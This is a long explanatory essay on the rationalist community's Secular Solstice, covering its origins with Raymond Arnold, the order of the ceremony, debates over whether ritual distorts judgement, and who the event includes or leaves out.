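# The Secular Solstice and the rationalist community: ritual, belonging and the charge of cultishness

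## What is the Secular Solstice, and who attends it?

The Secular Solstice is a ceremony of group singing, speeches and a minute of darkness, held on or near the longest night of the year. It involves no god. Raymond Arnold, a web developer, held the first one in New York in December 2011. It has since become the main shared ritual of the rationalist community, the people and groups that formed around the writings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. Berkeley, California, is one of the community's main centres.

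Rationalists want to reason better by noticing their own biases and changing their minds when the evidence changes. Yudkowsky's essays on how to do this, the Sequences, are the community's best-known shared texts. His blog grew into LessWrong, the forum where members debate many topics, including the Solstice. Arnold now helps run LessWrong.

Many rationalists also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Both groups worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Most rationalists who worry about this think advanced AI is the most likely cause, and many of them work on preventing such a catastrophe. The guest list for the 2025 ceremony in Berkeley included researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular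 Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*.

### From an apartment to a theatre

Arnold had left Catholicism for humanism but still loved his family's Christmas Eve. In *Solstice Season 2025* (2025), he recalled that more than twenty relatives and friends would crowd around a dinner table, then sing by the living room fire for hours. He wanted a similar evening with stories he could believe, so in December 2011 he and 19 friends squeezed into a New York apartment lit with oil lamps, plasma balls and imitation lightsabers. They sang, put out the lights until one candle remained, then put that out too and sat in the dark before lighting everything again.

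People often tell Arnold, not always as a compliment, that the Solstice reminds them of midnight Mass. He wrote in *Holidays, Sunday Assemblies and Rules of Three*, a collection of posts from the Secular Solstice organizers' website, that he had not copied the Mass and that the elements he knowingly borrowed came from Baptist practice. His family's party had no candles or sermons. He added candles because putting them out is dramatic. He added the story told in darkness later, after deciding that the group should face its most frightening truths together and then hear a reason to keep going.

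Fifty people filled his house for the second Solstice, in 2012, and a group in Ohio held its own, which included a wedding. About 150 people came through slush and bitter cold to the 2013 event in midtown Manhattan. In her speech *Solstice, Then And Now*, Maia Werbos, an organizer who first sang the songs at a rationalist gathering in early 2012, counts the 2013 event as the first official Solstice.

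A year later the event had spread well beyond New York. Arnold's report on that season, *State of the Solstice 2014* (2014), covers five gatherings. About 130 people attended in the Bay Area, 50 to 60 in Seattle and 180 in New York. In San Diego, about 100 adults and 20 children attended a Solstice run by local secular groups with no tie to LessWrong. The Leipzig group spent three days designing and holding its own ritual. Arnold put the group's size at around 20, but one of the participants corrected him to 13.

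### The ceremony in order

In his instructions for new organizers on the Secular Solstice website, Arnold describes an evening of about two hours, three quarters of it music and the rest stories, speeches and readings. Organizers may change almost all of this, but he asks them to keep the Solstice arc, the movement from light into darkness and back to light, which follows humanity from its past through its present troubles to its possible future.

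The opening has to be cheerful and easy to sing. The musician who ran the songs in Boston explains in *Boston Solstice 2025 Retrospective* (2025) that "This Little Light of Mine" came first because nearly everyone knows it, and people need to feel early on that singing together is the point of the evening. Other cities use Federici and Arnold's "Bring the Light" for the same purpose. A leader calls out to the sun in the imagery of different eras, and the audience answers. If a third of the room already knows the song, nobody has to teach it to the rest, but such a simple song can become tedious.

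To help newcomers who could not sing, Anna Tchetchetkine, who led the creative side of the 2023 Bay Area event, told her audience to predict the next note, sing it aloud and correct it if it was wrong. She called this "calibration practice" in *Introduction (Bay 2023)* (Tchetchetkine, 2023), joking about the rationalist habit of checking one's confidence against results.

Readings and short speeches come between the songs. At the Boston solstice in 2025, these included two pieces by Yudkowsky, poems by Edna St. Vincent Millay and Dylan Thomas, and a talk on the Chartists, the working-class movement for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain. One speaker told the audience that he would slip in something false later in the programme and asked them to challenge it, which several people tried to do.

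The organizers gradually darken the room as the material grows sadder, by putting out candles in a living room or dimming the house lights in a theatre. When one candle is left, someone tells a story by its light, usually a personal one, about hardships that the speaker or the community has been through. Arnold's one condition for this story, in his 2014 report, was that it should give people reason to hope "without resorting to comforting falsehoods". Then the speaker blows out the candle and everyone sits in the dark for a minute. Arnold told organizers that if they pictured only one thing when planning a Solstice, it should be this moment.

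The light returns with "Brighter Than Today", a song by Arnold that led him to create the holiday. The opening verse, as given in Secular Solstice's *Brighter than Today*, is about a woman in a distant winter who strikes a stone until it sparks. The others tell her she is not fit to control forces that belong to the gods, but she raises her torch anyway. Later verses mention cured diseases and the stars. The song is meant to turn the mood from grief to resolve while people relight their candles, and it is the only one the Boston group sings every year.

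The rest of the ceremony is brighter and looks further ahead. The programme in Secular Solstice's *North America 2020* (2020) continued with the Beatles' "Here Comes the Sun" and then songs about human progress. Berkeley ended its 2025 ceremony with "Five Thousand Years", in which Arnold imagines people who have travelled beyond Earth waving goodbye to a dying sun.

The form has stayed fairly stable, but the content has changed. Werbos recalled that early programmes borrowed more songs from other traditions, and community members have since written or rewritten more and more of the material. They argue over edits to the lyrics every year because they want the songs to be accurate. Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, many of them have come to think the world may end soon, and organizers now include more pieces about finding meaning in limited time.

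### The attempt at a holiday for all atheists

Arnold intended the holiday for more than one online community. In his posts for the organizers' site, he argued that people in a modern city have endless entertainment but few occasions when their whole "tribe" comes together over something it cares about. Religious people still have such occasions, and he thought humanists could too, if somebody made an event worth choosing over everything else on offer that night.

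In *Solstice/Ritual/Megameetups, 2013*, a message to his mailing list, Arnold (2013) proposed a 2013 New York Solstice for mainstream skeptics and humanists, in an auditorium with at least 100 seats and, if he could manage it, 800. A smaller event for LessWrong readers would be more openly transhumanist, reflecting the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. He also wanted a website separate from LessWrong, partly so that outsiders could find the holiday and partly to avoid bothering LessWrong readers who had no interest in ritual.

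Arnold drew a lesson from HumanLight, a December holiday that humanist organizations had been promoting. He thought it had never really caught on because it was too flexible. People could celebrate it on any day and with any customs, so long as the theme was humanity as a force for good. Arnold believed a holiday needed something definite at its centre, so he fixed the arc of the Solstice and left the rest open.

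Arnold wanted a mixed audience, but much of the Solstice's distinctive content came from LessWrong. At the 2014 New York event, which he ran with two secular congregations as co-sponsors, he tried to put ideas from LessWrong and effective altruism into the language of the general secular movement. About half of the 180 people who attended came from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and half from other secular groups. In feedback from that season's events, LessWrong and transhumanist material proved divisive, even among LessWrong readers. Complete newcomers hardly minded it, and some missed even fairly direct messages against death. The discomfort came mostly from people who knew the ideas and either disliked them or feared that their friends would.

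By January 2017, Arnold thought the New York event had succeeded with only one of its two audiences. In *Humanist vs Transhumanism. Hippies vs Techies*, Arnold (2017) wrote that it gave LessWrong people a sense of "your people", but that a mainstream humanist might find it fun, beautiful and even meaningful without finding anything specific enough to make it feel like their own event. He named four values that secular people outside the community tend to hold (universal love and tolerance, sustainability, reverence for nature, and collectivism) and asked whether the programme could make more room for them.

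Several rationalists on the list answered that they did not share these values and would not enjoy celebrating them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped with the food in 2012, called collectivism "History's Greatest Monster". Glen Raphael, one of whose songs Boston still uses, found the egalitarian impulse frightening and favoured science and economic growth wherever sustainability conflicted with them. Mowshowitz looked for common ground in the four values and found some. "Five Thousand Years" is clearly about sustainability, and the programme already had songs in awe of nature. But he pointed out that if the Solstice already contained the acceptable versions of these ideas and outsiders still felt that something was off, adding more would probably not help.

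A conversation with Mowshowitz then helped Arnold clarify that he wanted to say more at the Solstice about the far future and about death as an evil. Many humanists hear "living forever" and think of overpopulation, carbon footprints and frail people kept alive too long. Arnold doubted he could change their minds in one evening and thought it unethical to use a ritual to try. So he spoke in open-ended metaphors about lasting stories and memories, but found that they were unclear to everyone, including rationalists. Rasmus Eide, another member of the list, told him he was trying to give two incompatible groups the same feeling of ownership. Eide said Arnold could give up on that feeling, alienate one group, or hold two separate events. Mowshowitz agreed and regretted not having said so himself.

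Arnold admitted that his evidence about outsiders was thin. It came from a handful of people, including his parents, his sister, his grandmother, a guest singer and the head of a secular congregation, and it is a better guide to what he was struggling with than to what the wider secular public thought. The arc from light to dark to light does not seem to have been the obstacle. San Diego's secular groups had used it without any rationalists, and the announcement *Dec 2016 Winter Solstice* (2016) invited people in Silicon Valley to a secular ceremony with the same arc, plus a bar, a band and "Wonderwall". But the particular outlook of the original songs and speeches did not carry over to other audiences. The rationalists wanted that outlook undiluted, and in city after city they kept volunteering to organize.

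By 2024 one organizer, Speyer, was defining the event as a holiday "designed by and for rationalists", with no mention of atheists in general (*What is Solstice?*, 2024). Arnold has acknowledged as much.

### Size, audience and the 2026 season

The Bay Area ceremony is the largest. It drew 130 people in 2014 and planned for 300 in 2016, according to Bay Area Solstice's *2016 Bay Area Winter Solstice* (2016). In 2022 it overflowed into a second room with a video link, and in 2025 nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley theatre. New York's ceremony is also among the largest, and around a hundred people usually stay at a hostel that weekend for a "megameetup" of talks and parties.

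Most other Solstices are far smaller. Boston had about 45 people in 2025. The Copenhagen ceremony seated 12 around a living-room table, as its host wrote in *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* (2025). That season's listings also included Montreal, Seattle, Chicago, Austin, Kansas City, a farmhouse in Maryland, a weekend retreat in Kent and an AI safety centre in Moscow, and LessWrong (2025) carried notices for Bremen and Paris. Arnold also encourages people to hold a "smolstice", a small ceremony at home or around a campfire, which is closer to the family evening that gave him the idea.

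The Secular Solstice draws a fairly narrow audience. A reporter at the 2014 Bay Area event described the crowd in Religion News Service's *Secular Solstice* as almost entirely white and mostly under 30. Arnold wrote in 2017 that the event attracted hippies, leftists and several kinds of libertarian, but no Republicans. Effective altruists hear of it on their movement's forum, where *Registrations Open for 2024 NYC Secular Solstice* (2024) appeared. Some regulars treat the trip as a pilgrimage, and friends of Tchetchetkine came to Berkeley from Paris and Berlin in 2025.

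A pseudonymous organizer opened the usual announcement thread for the winter of 2026, *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026* (Screwtape, 2026), on 19 November. It had two entries on its first day. New York will hold its ceremony on 19 December at a hostel on Amsterdam Avenue, again as part of a megameetup, and Boston will hold its own on 2 January in Somerville. The Bay Area had not yet posted a date in the thread.

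## Can ritual be used without weakening judgement?

Singing about an idea in the dark among friends can make it feel truer without adding any evidence for it, which is a problem for people who want their beliefs to follow the evidence. LessWrong readers raised this worry as soon as Arnold described the first Solstice there in December 2011. Some assumed he knew what he was doing, and others thought he was meddling with forces he did not understand. Arnold called the fear reasonable and answered it ten days later in an essay, *The Value (and Danger) of Ritual*.

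### What Arnold hoped to gain

Arnold began with the pleasure people take in songs and stories that they share with their group. He saw no reason to give that up if a safe form existed. He pointed out that humans also have an urge to hit the enemy tribesman with a rock, and that ball games satisfy it without a war.

Ritual might also comfort people who had left a religion. Many former believers had built their lives around a congregation, and Arnold thought a secular ceremony could help them settle into atheism. It might even help people who still believed, if they saw that they could leave without losing the songs and the company.

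The benefit he cared about most was emotional. Practice at reasoning had made him better at choosing good solutions, but it had not made him feel anything about them. A million starving strangers moved him less than one smiling orphan he could hand a Christmas present, and people in the distant future moved him less still. After several weeks of writing the Solstice's story of past, present and future, he felt he was finally giving existential risk the weight it deserved. He had not committed to helping the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but he thought he could now act if he found good evidence that it was effective.

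This is a modest claim, since Arnold still wanted the evidence before acting. But he had just spent weeks making himself feel the risk he was trying to weigh. He did not think the first ceremony had had the same effect on his guests. When an attendee later told him that the songs had made a danger feel real, Arnold replied that few people had said so.

### What he feared

Arnold expected to lose some readers. Skeptics who had escaped a religion might see an article about a night of ritual and close the page. He accepted this because he thought the ritual's emotional pull would attract others, as the parables and litanies in the Sequences already had. Comments on the 2012 ceremony suggest that his concern was justified. One long-time reader vowed never to send anyone a link to the site, and another, who promoted rationality workshops to outsiders, said from experience that such posts put many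 people off.

Arnold worried more about reinforcing ideas that might be wrong. Yudkowsky calls the extreme case a happy death spiral, in which each compliment to an idea makes the next easier to believe, until the idea seems to explain or solve everything. Arnold's example was "Singularity", a song in the 2011 programme. It is about the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and remakes the world. The chorus sounded silly when he sang it alone, but at the ceremony people got up, waved their arms and belted it out. He loved being in a group that took this outlandish idea seriously, but he also found it "slightly terrifying". One guest told him anonymously that it had felt like "worshipping" the Singularity.

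Arnold considered dropping every song about a specific and uncertain idea, but he thought "Science!" or "Humanism!" made a weak rallying cry, and he left the question open in the essay. In the comments under his next essay, *Designing Ritual* (2012), he said he would probably cut "Singularity" because it sounded borderline religious and needed instruments. A reader who had also felt uneasy about the song suggested a better reason, that it never mentions the possibility of a hostile AI. This omission matters because a death spiral starts with praise that leaves out the bad outcome.

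Deliberate self-modification scared Arnold more than the singing did. People can enjoy an evening of songs and go home much as they came, but using ritual to change what they care about is risky, and he thought the risk might be greatest when they felt sure of their reasons. His own judgement suffered while he prepared a ritual. In *Designing Ritual* he recalled three weeks of "wallowing in existential despair" over grim texts, after which he could hardly tell which passages were moving and botched the editing of a central reading. He advised future organizers to leave time for their brains to recover before the final draft.

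### One night against a year of conversation

Arnold's main defence can be set out in four steps:

1. Ritual reinforces ideas, including wrong ones.
2. Constant discussion of the same ideas among peers reinforces them more.
3. People who discuss such ideas already have to guard against groupthink.
4. So a few nights of singing each year add little danger and call for little extra care.

Hardly anyone in the debate denied that ritual reinforces ideas. One 2011 commenter who supported Arnold wrote that ritual's express purpose was to produce death spirals, so rationalists should use it only for ideas they considered settled. But supporters disagreed about how strong the effect was. An organizer in Columbus, Ohio, who wrote as daenerys, called rituals powerful things for "our primitive monkey brains" and wanted to use that power. The blogger Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain, attended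 the 2012 ceremony and called it beautiful but not life-altering. A defence of the Solstice cannot rely on both descriptions, because a ceremony that can fix a good idea in someone's mind can also fix a bad one.

Arnold's case rests mainly on comparing ritual with ordinary talk, and on a simple count of hours he is right. The ceremony takes one evening, while many members read and argue about AI all year. Repetition makes a subject seem important, and frequent news about it makes supporting examples easy to recall. A reader described another everyday practice, the routine use of significance tests in science, as a ritual with both good and bad effects. Researchers perform these tests far more often than once a year.

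But people rarely interrupt a song the way they might interrupt a conversation. The two influences may also reinforce each other. If a two-hour ceremony makes friends closer, they may give more weight to each other's opinions for the rest of the year, and daenerys said her group held its ritual precisely to bring its members closer. In a later thread, a designer of rationalist holidays cited Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people went along with a group's plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines, to explain why fellow-feeling was a useful tool.

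The argument is weakest on groupthink. Arnold wrote that his readers *should* already be working hard to guard against it, but that doesn't show that they were. The commenter who wanted to ritualize only settled ideas believed a rationalist could give in to the ceremony and become level-headed again in the parking lot. Someone replied that this was overconfident, and the commenter partly agreed.

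Arnold's argument is a good reply to anyone who would ban the Solstice but still discuss the Singularity with the same people every week, though it does not show that either habit is safe.

### The objections of 2011 and 2012

A British commenter in 2011 found the idea of rationalists inventing rituals cringeworthy, but admitted that this might be a British reaction. The commenter's more serious worry came from the essayist Paul Graham, who argues that people reason badly about anything that has become part of their identity. Mixing an ideology with friendship and fun, the commenter wrote, was likely to create "unwarranted attachment to said ideology". The commenter suggested just holding a party instead, and perhaps reading something aloud.

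Arnold replied that 90% of what he had gained from LessWrong came from finding a community in person. Another commenter pointed out that Graham allows an exception for scientists. Graham compares calling yourself a scientist to putting a sign in a cupboard saying that it must be kept empty, because the label commits you only to following the evidence. This is a good defence of a ceremony about changing one's mind, but a poor one of "Singularity", or of any programme with definite views on death and the future.

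The longest argument came a year later. Said Achmiz, a New York reader who had been to a meetup or two, wrote that reports of the 2012 ceremony gave him a strong sense of "ick". Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, took this for a dislike of religion and answered that religion had no right to monopolize the human sense of the sacred. Achmiz said Sotala had misread him. He had felt that sense himself, most recently while watching Carl Sagan's *Cosmos*, but feeling it as part of a crowd frightened him, and he avoided spectator sports and protests for the same reason. He objected strongly to reading Yudkowsky aloud only to produce an emotion, but not if people meant to think about the text and discuss it.

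Alexander distinguished brainwashing, which changes a person's beliefs, from inspiration, which helps them live up to the beliefs they already have. He argued that school graduations, weddings and birthday parties all carry a slight risk of brainwashing, but he would not abolish them just because no one had proved them harmless. He also proposed testing a ceremony by asking whether he would have approved of everything in it beforehand. He said he would have, and thought this would not be true of simple brainwashing. The test is a reasonable way to detect a new belief, but it would miss increased confidence in an existing one, which is enough to cause a happy death spiral.

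Daenerys made the boldest case for ritual. She argued that agreeing that an idea is true often doesn't change what a person does the next day, because intuition is much stronger than reason, like an elephant with a small rider. Reciting a principle together, in her view, can train intuition. Her group had recited two litanies about facing the truth, and she wanted their ideas as deep in her mind as she could get them. Achmiz wanted them there only as deeply as their truth and usefulness warranted, "and absolutely no deeper than that".

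This exchange contains most of the dispute. Daenerys's argument is strong for a habit such as admitting mistakes, which people often endorse but fail to practise. It would be much weaker for a forecast, which a person may need to drop quickly. Arnold's hope of giving existential risk its proper emotional weight falls between the two, because the principle that future lives matter can stay fixed, but the size of the danger is an estimate that may need revising.

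Achmiz also thought that ritual puts unusual pressure on people, because sitting one out may offend the group, whereas a guest who skips a board game only misses some fun. Daenerys and Alexander both replied that guests had known what to expect. The organizers had advertised a ritual and set aside the next day for people who wanted to meet without one. Alexander added that only two of LessWrong's top ten contributors had attended, and Yudkowsky was not one of them. One guest who enjoyed the ceremony reported staying silent during some of the songs without feeling left out.

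Voluntary attendance answers the charge of coercion, but another commenter, Risto Saarelma, complained that people who skip a ceremony devoted to the community might conclude that they do not much care about the community. He contrasted this with skipping game night, from which they might conclude only that they do not much like board games. Alexander conceded that "community building" sounded exclusionary, said he would stop using it as a justification, and suggested billing the event as "Come and sing and feel emotions."

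Achmiz found it unsettling to see Yudkowsky's essays on independent thought used like a sermon, although he admired the writing and did not consider this the biggest problem. Arnold shared the concern about relying on one author, and his own editing somewhat supports it. He cut the Sequences drastically to fit them into an evening, and in 2011 he reduced one dialogue, on how evolution produced love, to its "poetic" sections. He later judged this a mistake because the shortened version was less moving. A critic would add that the audience heard the conclusion without much of the reasoning.

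### A litany that fails its own test

Arnold hoped that rituals about reasoning would be safer than rituals about particular beliefs. The obvious candidate was the Litany of Tarski, named after the logician Alfred Tarski. The speaker picks a statement and recites that they want to believe it is true if it is true, and false if it is false. Arnold warned in 2011 that the words are useless unless the speaker seriously considers both possibilities. By 2012 he suspected that reciting the litany in a group was harmless fun but led few people to reflect on anything useful.

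The litany also has a logical limit. It works for a statement such as "the sun is larger than the Earth", which stays true whatever anyone believes. But Arnold had applied it to possible futures, including one in which simulated brains outcompete humanity in a race to the bottom. In a discussion after a Boston ceremony, he said he regretted this, because what people believe about such a future can affect whether it happens.

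Suppose that the chance of this disaster is 50% if everyone is sure it will not happen, and 20% if everyone is sure it will, because worried people work to prevent it. If the chance falls at a steady rate as people's average confidence in the disaster rises, that confidence matches the actual chance only at about 38%. The litany offers only a choice between believing and disbelieving, so it cannot lead anyone to 38%. It also treats the future as something to discover, although the people reciting it could be changing that future.

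An attendee replied with a purer version of the paradox, a statement that is true only if you give it less than a 10% chance. Giving it a lower chance makes it true, so you should have believed it, while giving it a higher chance makes it false. The attendee explained that MIRI's researchers had found a consistent answer, which is to assign it 10% while being only approximately certain that you have done so. This solves the logical problem but would be hard for a group to recite. The attendee also doubted that raising awareness reduced existential risk by much, so expecting the worst might still be rational. Arnold thought the question was worth posing, but he felt responsible for what a whole audience might come to believe. He left the litany out of that year's large ceremony, and it later disappeared from the Solstice.

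### The safeguards

Readers began proposing rules in 2011. One wanted everyone to be free to stay silent or break from the script rather than say something they thought false, and wanted organizers to change any script that people often broke. The same reader also ruled out compulsory alcohol and dangerous symbolic acts. Another objected that a list of forbidden things tempts people to assume that everything else is fine. Arnold invited nervous readers to watch him as a "Rationalist Confessor", an outsider who checks a group's thinking. When a commenter called Arminius suggested spilling a few drops of blood to show commitment, Arnold refused. He wanted strict limits set well short of anything truly harmful.

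His fullest statement is *On Rationalist Solstice and Epistemic Caution*, a December 2018 essay based on a disclaimer he had printed in Solstice songbooks since 2012. It describes four main safeguards.

Arnold first states the ceremony's assumptions: evidence and rational inquiry are the best tools for understanding the world, physics is indifferent to suffering, people are right to want to change things, death is bad, and AI will probably have a dramatic effect on the future. He asks people to consider "in the light of day", before they come, whether these ideas are true and good enough to cement with emotional tricks. When an empirical claim is specific, he wants the lyrics to be less specific, because the community must be ready to discard the claim "no matter how pretty a song lyric". He also says organizers should review the principles and the programme every year.

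The advice to reflect beforehand is sound, but it makes a large exception for people who are unsure about the principles. They may still take part if they trust that the ritual is a good thing to experience, and they have the most to lose if that trust is misplaced. Vague lyrics also make the yearly review harder. Somebody can remove a song if it predicts something definite and turns out to be wrong, but a song about light and darkness makes no prediction that could fail. Vagueness protects people from committing to a forecast, but it also makes the mood hard to refute.

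There is some evidence about how well the safeguards work on the programmes, but almost none about how well they work on the people. Organizers do respond to complaints, as they did over the litany. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, Jeffrey Heninger (2024) described attending the 2023 Berkeley ceremony as a practising Christian who worked at an AI safety office. About five people had told him that they particularly wanted his opinion. He disagreed at length with the whole narrative, and he credited the organizers with engaging constructively. He also corrected one song's astronomy in a short post called *Constellations are Younger than Continents*. By December 2025 it had the highest score of any post in LessWrong's index of Solstice posts, which suggests that the community rewards people for finding mistakes in its songs.

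Revision has been uneven, however. One Bay Area attendee complained that important speeches were unchanged from the year before, asked whether anyone had learned anything new, and worried about a false appearance of consensus. It is also easier to correct a lyric about the stars than to notice that a roomful of people has become overconfident. To find out whether a ceremony has that effect, someone would have to ask attendees to estimate the relevant risks before and after it, and compare their estimates with those of similar people who stayed at home. Nobody in these debates cited such a study.

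### Were the critics answered?

The community adopted the Solstice, and objections became rarer. Years later, in the comments under Arnold's essay *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*, he and Achmiz disagreed about why. Achmiz still thought the community had made a poor choice, but he accepted that it was entitled to make it. He rejected the suggestion that the dissenters had been silly and had quietly realised it.

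Arnold replied that some people had begun annoyed or worried, attended for a couple of years, and decided that the event was not bad in the way they had feared. He knew of fewer than ten such people, and of fewer than ten who still disliked it. He had never heard of anyone moving from approval to disapproval, and invited any reader who had done so to speak up. He also recalled that Achmiz, after attending one early Solstice, had found it less cringeworthy than expected but worried about the Litany of Tarski. Achmiz thought this recollection plausible.

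Achmiz's main point was that Arnold will hear from too few people who still dislike the Solstice, because they are less likely to spend time with the man who created it. The earlier threads support Achmiz. One participant noticed in 2012 that people who found the ritual creepy usually commented once or not at all, while enthusiasts commented repeatedly. Arnold knew about this bias and had asked uncomfortable readers to speak up that year, if only so that he could count them.

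Rationalists call a related process "evaporative cooling". As doubters leave a group, the average member becomes more convinced, although nobody has changed their mind. In 2011 Arnold listed it among the dangers his readers should guard against. Some critics were certainly persuaded. But we would expect complaints to decline either if the worries were unfounded or if the worried people had left, and a handful of acquaintances on each side is too few to show which mattered more.

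Achmiz can no longer argue this point on LessWrong, because the forum's head administrator banned him for three years in 2025 for reasons unrelated to ritual. The administrator explained in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that years of effort had failed to change the way Achmiz commented.

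## Does the Solstice hold the community together, and whom does it leave out?

Rationalists live in many cities and do much of their talking online, so two of them can argue for years without meeting. A yearly ceremony might bring them closer by giving them a reason to travel to the same place, where they sing in unison and sit through something uncomfortable together. They also learn songs that other cities use, so a visitor from Boston can join in "Brighter Than Today" in New York.

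### What research on ritual suggests

Sunday Assembly, a network of secular congregations that meet for songs and talks, resembles the Solstice enough to be a useful comparison. For *United on Sunday* (2021), Sarah Charles and colleagues surveyed people before and after Sunday Assembly gatherings and Christian services. People's sense of closeness to the group rose about as much at the secular meetings as in church, so the effect does not seem to require worship of a god. In both settings, people whose mood improved more also tended to feel closer to the group.

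That last result makes the Solstice a harder case, because it makes people sad on purpose. If good mood accounts for much of the bonding, then the bonding depends heavily on the songs after the darkness, and somebody who goes home miserable may not feel closer to anyone. The researchers also had no comparison group doing something else together, such as eating a meal, and they measured the change on the day, whereas the effect of a Solstice has to last until the next one a year later.

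Group size also matters. *Singing and Social Bonding* (2016), by Daniel Weinstein and colleagues, studied a community choir whose members normally sang in groups of 20 to 80 and sometimes combined into a choir of 232. Singers felt closer to their small choir than to the combined one both before and after rehearsal, but closeness increased more when the combined choir rehearsed. This looks much like a Solstice weekend, when people from small local groups fill one hall. But choir members practise regularly, while many people at a Solstice are hearing the songs for the first time.

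In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested whether demanding rules help a group last, on the theory that only committed members would accept them. Using historical records of 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States, they compared how many such rules each commune had, such as bans on alcohol or limits on dress, with how long it lasted. Religious communes with more of these rules lasted longer, but secular communes with more rules did not. The finding is a correlation, and a commune asks far more of its members than the Solstice, which takes an evening and perhaps a flight. Still, it gives a secular organizer little reason to think that a more demanding Solstice would hold people together.

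### Who comes, and how far effective altruism is involved

The direct evidence is mostly about travel and guest lists. According to *Secular Solstice Round Up 2024* (Speyer, 2024), enough people travel long distances to a Solstice that organizers add a weekend of talks and games to make more of the trip. Berkeley's 2025 ceremony followed a daytime megameetup at Lighthaven, a conference centre where out-of-town visitors could also stay. Tchetchetkine told Religion News Service that the Solstice is the community's biggest event. The guest list that year included people from AI companies and staff from MIRI and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits.

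The Bay Area organizers have long presented the evening as a way to meet like-minded people. In *The Bay Area Solstice* (2014), an announcement for an expected audience of around 80, they promised that guests would "recognize each other as allies and agents". Organizers also hand the work on to others. After the 2020 event, Arnold, Alex Altair and Laura Vaughan (2021) advertised in *Bay and/or Global Solstice Job Search* for successors, ideally an experienced organizer paired with an apprentice.

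All this shows that people value the Solstice, but not that it binds them together. Someone who flies from Berlin to Berkeley to sing with friends was probably attached to the community already. A better test would be to follow similar members who did and did not attend, and check who was still in touch with whom a year later.

Effective altruists take part as individuals, and the two movements' events sometimes fall close together. In June 2018, soon after EA Global, effective altruism's main conference, about 100 people went to the Marin Headlands, north of San Francisco, for a summer solstice. The account on the Secular Solstice website contrasts the conference's planning and networking with a day when "it's nice to be".

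Arnold has argued that organizations sensitive about their reputation should stay apart from ritual. This is harder for their staff, who may attend in a personal capacity and still appear in a news report. Arnold's own employer, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, has not kept much distance, since the 2025 visitors and the afterparty were on its premises.

### A false consensus, and the case for a smaller ceremony

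The attendee who complained of a false appearance of consensus after the 2017 Bay Area event had enjoyed the performances, but thought a community devoted to reasoning should have built a different kind of ritual. Its organizers would know how each song and story affected the audience's emotions, and would explain this beforehand so that people could give informed consent. They would give everyone five minutes to decide whether to go on, set aside a place where objectors could stand and be counted, and occasionally drop the best-loved part of the ceremony. They would also plant dissenters in the audience. This last idea has some support from Asch, who found that people conformed much less when even one other person broke from the majority.

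The attendee also thought the Bay Area Solstice had begun to emphasize community more than existential risk, but had not made the audience any better at acting as a community.

Arnold sympathized but thought most of this would fail in a large hall. He replied that songs become sacred partly by staying the same, and that writing a new programme every year would exhaust the volunteers. He had written another song, "Endless Light", so that one year people could practise letting go of "Brighter Than Today", but he thought such a swap should happen only every five to seven years. He also thought that keeping only what everybody agreed with would make the ceremony too bland to inspire anyone. He was more hopeful about a silent but visible sign of disagreement during the ceremony and a place to argue afterwards, which the attendee said was roughly what they had proposed.

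Organizers can meet the demand for informed consent with little effort. *2025 Boston Solstice, Dec 27* (2025) told newcomers to expect talk of death and "some social pressure to join in the singing". A warning lets people stay away, but it doesn't reduce the pressure on those who come.

The attendee planned to spend the next winter with "five friends and one lonely stranger" instead. Arnold approved, and said there was still time to do it that year. He wrote that he had created the big Solstice because he wanted people to hold small ones, and a large event seemed the easiest way to show them what a Solstice was. The big event had become "more of a thing" than he intended, though he was glad of it.

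Arnold leans towards seeing the family ceremony as the real holiday, but Jeff Kaufman, a musician who helps organize the Boston Solstice, argued for the public one in a 2019 post, *Big Community Solstice*. Kaufman's choice is better for holding a scattered community together, because a ceremony at home mostly strengthens existing friendships and only the public one brings together strangers from different cities. But a small group can leave out a song that one member hates, which a gathering of 500 cannot do, so the home ceremony is also the easiest remedy for people who don't find the big event moving.

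### A Christian in the audience

Jeffrey Heninger, the Christian who attended the 2023 Berkeley ceremony, lived in a rationalist group house and had friends in the community. But he came away feeling that it was fine to have gone once and that he should not make a habit of it.

Heninger disagreed partly about what the darkness should teach. In his tradition, hardship can make people humble and turn them towards God. He thought the Solstice began with the same hardship but ended in pride, with humanity solving all its problems by its own efforts and spreading through the galaxy. He did not mind the story being secular, but he objected to what he called barbs at religion, most of which he thought the organizers could cut without losing anything. In "Brighter Than Today", for example, the woman with the torch has pious opponents. Heninger pointed out that the earliest evidence of controlled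 fire is much older than the earliest evidence of religion, so the songwriter had chosen to make religious people the enemy. Another song told the audience to let their faith die, and lines like these left him unwilling to link arms and sing.

Heninger's criticism of how the ceremony handled AI applies to atheists as well. The call for speeches, *Bay Winter Solstice* (2023), had listed existential risk as one theme among several, alongside mortality, humour and people who "desperately want to be okay". On the night, he heard more about AI risk than about any other problem. He guessed that the median person in the room put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 25%, compared with 5% for AI researchers and 0.5% for forecasters, and that the speakers were gloomier than their audience. His main objection was that everyone on stage treated the danger as common knowledge instead of arguing that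 it was real. He considered this a "Dark Art of Persuasion" because people often take their beliefs from what seems normal around them.

The songs of hope, in which a programmer dismantles the sun and minds run on computers, also jarred him. He argued that such dreams have inspired some of the people now building powerful AI, so the community was praising in song one cause of what it feared.

A longtime attendee who had organized small Solstices in Boston told Heninger that his sense of not belonging was accurate. The attendee said that the ceremony assumes a worldview without arguing for it, that its emotional core is the idea that no God will step in to save humanity, and that making it more religious would defeat the purpose. Heninger answered that he had never hoped for a more religious Solstice and wanted only modest changes. Another commenter compared LessWrong's attitude to religion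 with the way lipids repel water, meaning that the community wanted to keep religion out but not to destroy it.

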